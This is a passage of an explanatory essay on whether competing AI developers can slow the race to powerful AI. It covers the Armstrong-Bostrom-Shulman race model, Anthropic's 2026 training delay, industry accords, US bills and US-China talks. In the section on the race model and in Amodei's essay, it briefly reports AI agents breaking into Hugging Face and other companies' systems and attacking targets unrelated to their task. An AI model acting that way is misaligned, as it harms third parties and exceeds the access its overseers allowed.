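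The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that the total loss is limited in one model of a hiring market. The harm to particular people can be larger. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each employer instead ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got no interview. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the job, but anyone the models misjudged had no other employer to try.

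### Circuit breakers

When automated systems react to one another within seconds, people have no time to review their decisions. On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts that track the stock market. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. According to the two federal market regulators, high-speed traders then bought and resold the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, and some shares briefly sold for a cent, before the index recovered most of its loss within minutes.

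The futures market began to recover after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. The main stock exchanges already had rules for halting the whole market, but prices had not fallen far enough to trigger them. In response, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved too sharply. In 2013 they also lowered the threshold for a 15-minute halt of the whole market to a 7 per cent fall. These market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, stopped trading on four days in March 2020 and gave people time to decide what shares were worth. But the nearly 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015 made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares.

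Financial authorities worry that AI will make markets faster and more uniform. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian (2026) warns that trading and lending decisions are moving into real time and that synchronised strategies could make assets rise and fall together. In simulations published by the European Central Bank, some AI agents that learned by trial and error behaved like depositors in a bank run. Agents based on language models were less coordinated but harder to predict, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*. The Bank of England's July 2026 warnings focused on other dangers, including high share prices, borrowing and cyberattacks, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of England warns AI could become a growing source*.

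A circuit breaker halts trading without anyone having to admit a mistake, because the exchange sets the threshold in advance. Robodebt had nothing similar. A rule that suspended new debts once tribunals had overturned a certain share of them might have stopped the scheme years earlier, if the tribunals had reported their rulings and the department could not change the threshold. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider giving an independent body the power to audit them. An auditor could find the next unlawful formula sooner, but it would still have to persuade the government to stop using the formula unless it could also suspend the system itself.

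## Whether competing AI developers can agree to slow down

AI developers have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can halt all trading at once. A company that thinks the industry is moving too fast can slow down alone, seek an agreement with its rivals or ask governments to restrict them all. People who worry about the kind of multipolar trap Alexander described cite the race to build AI more often than any other example. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said they wanted to slow the race down, and their conduct since then is evidence of how well it fits Alexander's description.

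### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI is safe with probability equal to the *s* it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if teams do not mind who wins, and 1 if they think a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

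Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the challenger can draw level by choosing *s* − 0.2, and can win by going slightly lower. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.2 to the challenger, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The challenger holds back as long as *es* is no more than 0.2, so the leader chooses

*s* = 0.2 ÷ *e*,

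or complete safety if *e* is below 0.2. When *e* is 1, the leader's AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When *e* is 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent. The same team wins in every case, but the threat from behind makes its victory more dangerous.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these average risks of disaster:

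| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. More information also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is behind can win only by cutting safety, and the teams ahead have to allow for that. At the lower level of enmity, however, full disclosure is safer than each team knowing only about itself. The risk also falls when skill matters more than recklessness. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, two fully hostile teams with full information face a 30 per cent risk instead of 67 per cent.

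Parts of this fit today's developers well. There are few leading companies, and they are close together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that American developers are usually at most a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Enmity between the American and Chinese governments is high.

Other parts of the model fit real companies badly. Its teams choose their safety level once, and one team wins everything. Real companies release one AI system after another, earn money from each and watch what their rivals do, so they can reward restraint or retaliate, as in the repeated public-goods game. The model also leaves out learning from near misses, but real companies do get warnings. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026, beginning in July, when OpenAI disclosed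 that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems.

### Why slowing down may cost the leader less than it seems

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the speed of Chinese AI development depends on the speed of American development. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, copy methods that American companies have already proved and benefit from leaked ideas. The article compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. If this is right, the race is not the prisoner's dilemma that people often call it, because that requires each side's speed to be independent of the other's. A prisoner's dilemma is a two-player version of the public-goods game, and in this case it would mean that each side gains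 by going faster whatever the other does.

By one estimate, Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American models so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching a deal with China.

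The argument has limits, because a developer that keeps a finished model private can still use it for research. The argument is also of little use for understanding the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, since each can lead without the other's help. A company with an equal rival a few weeks behind risks much more by slowing down than a country whose rival is following its lead.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

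In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree, with government help, on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China.

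Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposed slowdown, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes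 next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

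Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in an October filing, before it listed its shares. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but it was not a new sacrifice. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new models in September and November.

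Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for delaying training. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because a major stock index added the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

Rivals responded with sympathy and proposals. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI had itself halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since published figures on how well its models predict text and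 suggested that developers use this measure to pace themselves. Companies do need a shared measure to agree on a limit to their pace, but the suggestion leaves open what that limit should be.

### Why the delay buys only days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a median estimate of two to three days for how long Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

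The six-week delay amounts to only a few days of lost progress because it stops one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. Staff keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the January run will benefit from those improvements. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days would lose the company about two and a half days of progress. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how narrow the pause is, and is not evidence that rivals would rush to take advantage.

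A complete halt by one company would not stop its rivals. If the closest rival is three months behind, even a permanent halt by the leader would delay the first dangerous model by about three months, unless that rival depends on the leader in the way ChinaTalk describes.

The 14-day wait matters more in the group's model, because it applies to each new generation and slows the loop in which AI improves AI. If developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of research by about two months and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that superintelligence would arrive about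 four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. During each wait, researchers use the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and none of these measures comes close to adding that much time. All the estimates rest on one model of how AI speeds up research, and Lifland stresses that its results are very uncertain. The estimates also measure only time, but if Anthropic's 18,000 repairs stop someone from stealing a powerful model, the delay will have been worth much more than three days.

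### What rivals have managed to agree on

Developers have cooperated on other things. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect newer standards, and both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

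Some AI developers have also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has made agreements with METR and three other organisations. In an early evaluation described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its development was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors speed up their research.

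The evaluators' access depends on the companies' goodwill, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the evaluators have received everything an employee would see. But judging by the race model, some secrecy is useful, because a rival that learned exactly how far ahead Anthropic was might cut corners to catch up. An evaluator can do the most good by reporting whether a company keeps its safety promises while revealing little about its capabilities. AI inspectors of the kind Forethought proposes might one day do this more cheaply.

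Both kinds of cooperation avoid the hardest part of a joint slowdown, which is that the more companies hold back, the more the remaining one gains by racing ahead. Withholding an attack on the internet's security did not set either company back in the race, and publishing it would have endangered the company's own systems and customers, so neither had much reason to break the agreement. A company can admit evaluators without showing them its most valuable secrets, whatever its rivals do. The statement also needed only two signatures, whereas a slowdown would have to include Google, Meta, xAI and eventually the Chinese developers, and someone would have to check on all of them for years.

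Amodei hopes that competition can instead push companies towards better safety practices, in a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. This plausibly helps with measures that require little sacrifice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone else to go faster. He adds that Anthropic's own best practices are still inadequate.

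Competition law is another obstacle. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of AI companies that agree to delay better products, just as they are of petrol stations that match each other's prices. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and he wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety. An exemption would have to distinguish delays that protect the public from delays that protect profits, and the companies know far more than any regulator about which kind they are proposing.

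The White House has given competing AI developers some room to talk to each other. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord at a meeting with Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz reads this as official permission for the companies to agree on safety.

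Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while meeting very different standards. It also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves.

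### Laws that would bind every developer

Amodei himself says that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everybody. Jack Clark of Anthropic reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people, including senior staff of its rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. A law could deter companies from refusing to comply, as a fine would deter the fish farmers from switching off their filters.

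Three proposals in the US Congress would go some way towards this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Otherwise they differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The version she introduced in July with a Republican colleague would have permanently overridden state laws, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, but she has since revised it.
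- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the last of these deals directly with speed, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Requiring approval before release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the feedback Amodei fears most. Congress has passed none of the three, but the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections have made a safety law of some kind more likely.

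States have moved faster, but their laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. By comparison, Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares in November. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

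These laws barely change the reward for going faster. They could still make a later agreement easier to keep, since developers will be less afraid that a rival is cheating if auditors visit all of them. The audits will help only if they examine what companies do before release, as well as the models they sell.

### Governments that are rivals themselves

No national law binds foreign developers. Lifland argues that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so it requires a deal between the two countries. He would pause American research at once to show that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate, and resume slowly if China refused. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* presents a scenario with a joint pause of a couple of years and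 elaborate measures to catch cheating. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

The two governments took a much smaller step in September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit and the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline doesn't limit either country's AI, but it could stop either government from mistaking a runaway program for an attack, which both have reason to want even while they race. China is also setting up a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Amodei wants tighter restrictions. Those controls may lengthen the American lead and so make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also give China a reason to see any proposed slowdown as a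 trick to keep it behind.

A treaty to slow AI development might take more than a decade, judging by talks on autonomous weapons. At UN talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Those talks needed agreement among many countries, whereas a handful of companies in two countries build the most capable AI. A smaller group should find it easier to reach a deal, but each member also has more to lose if another cheats.
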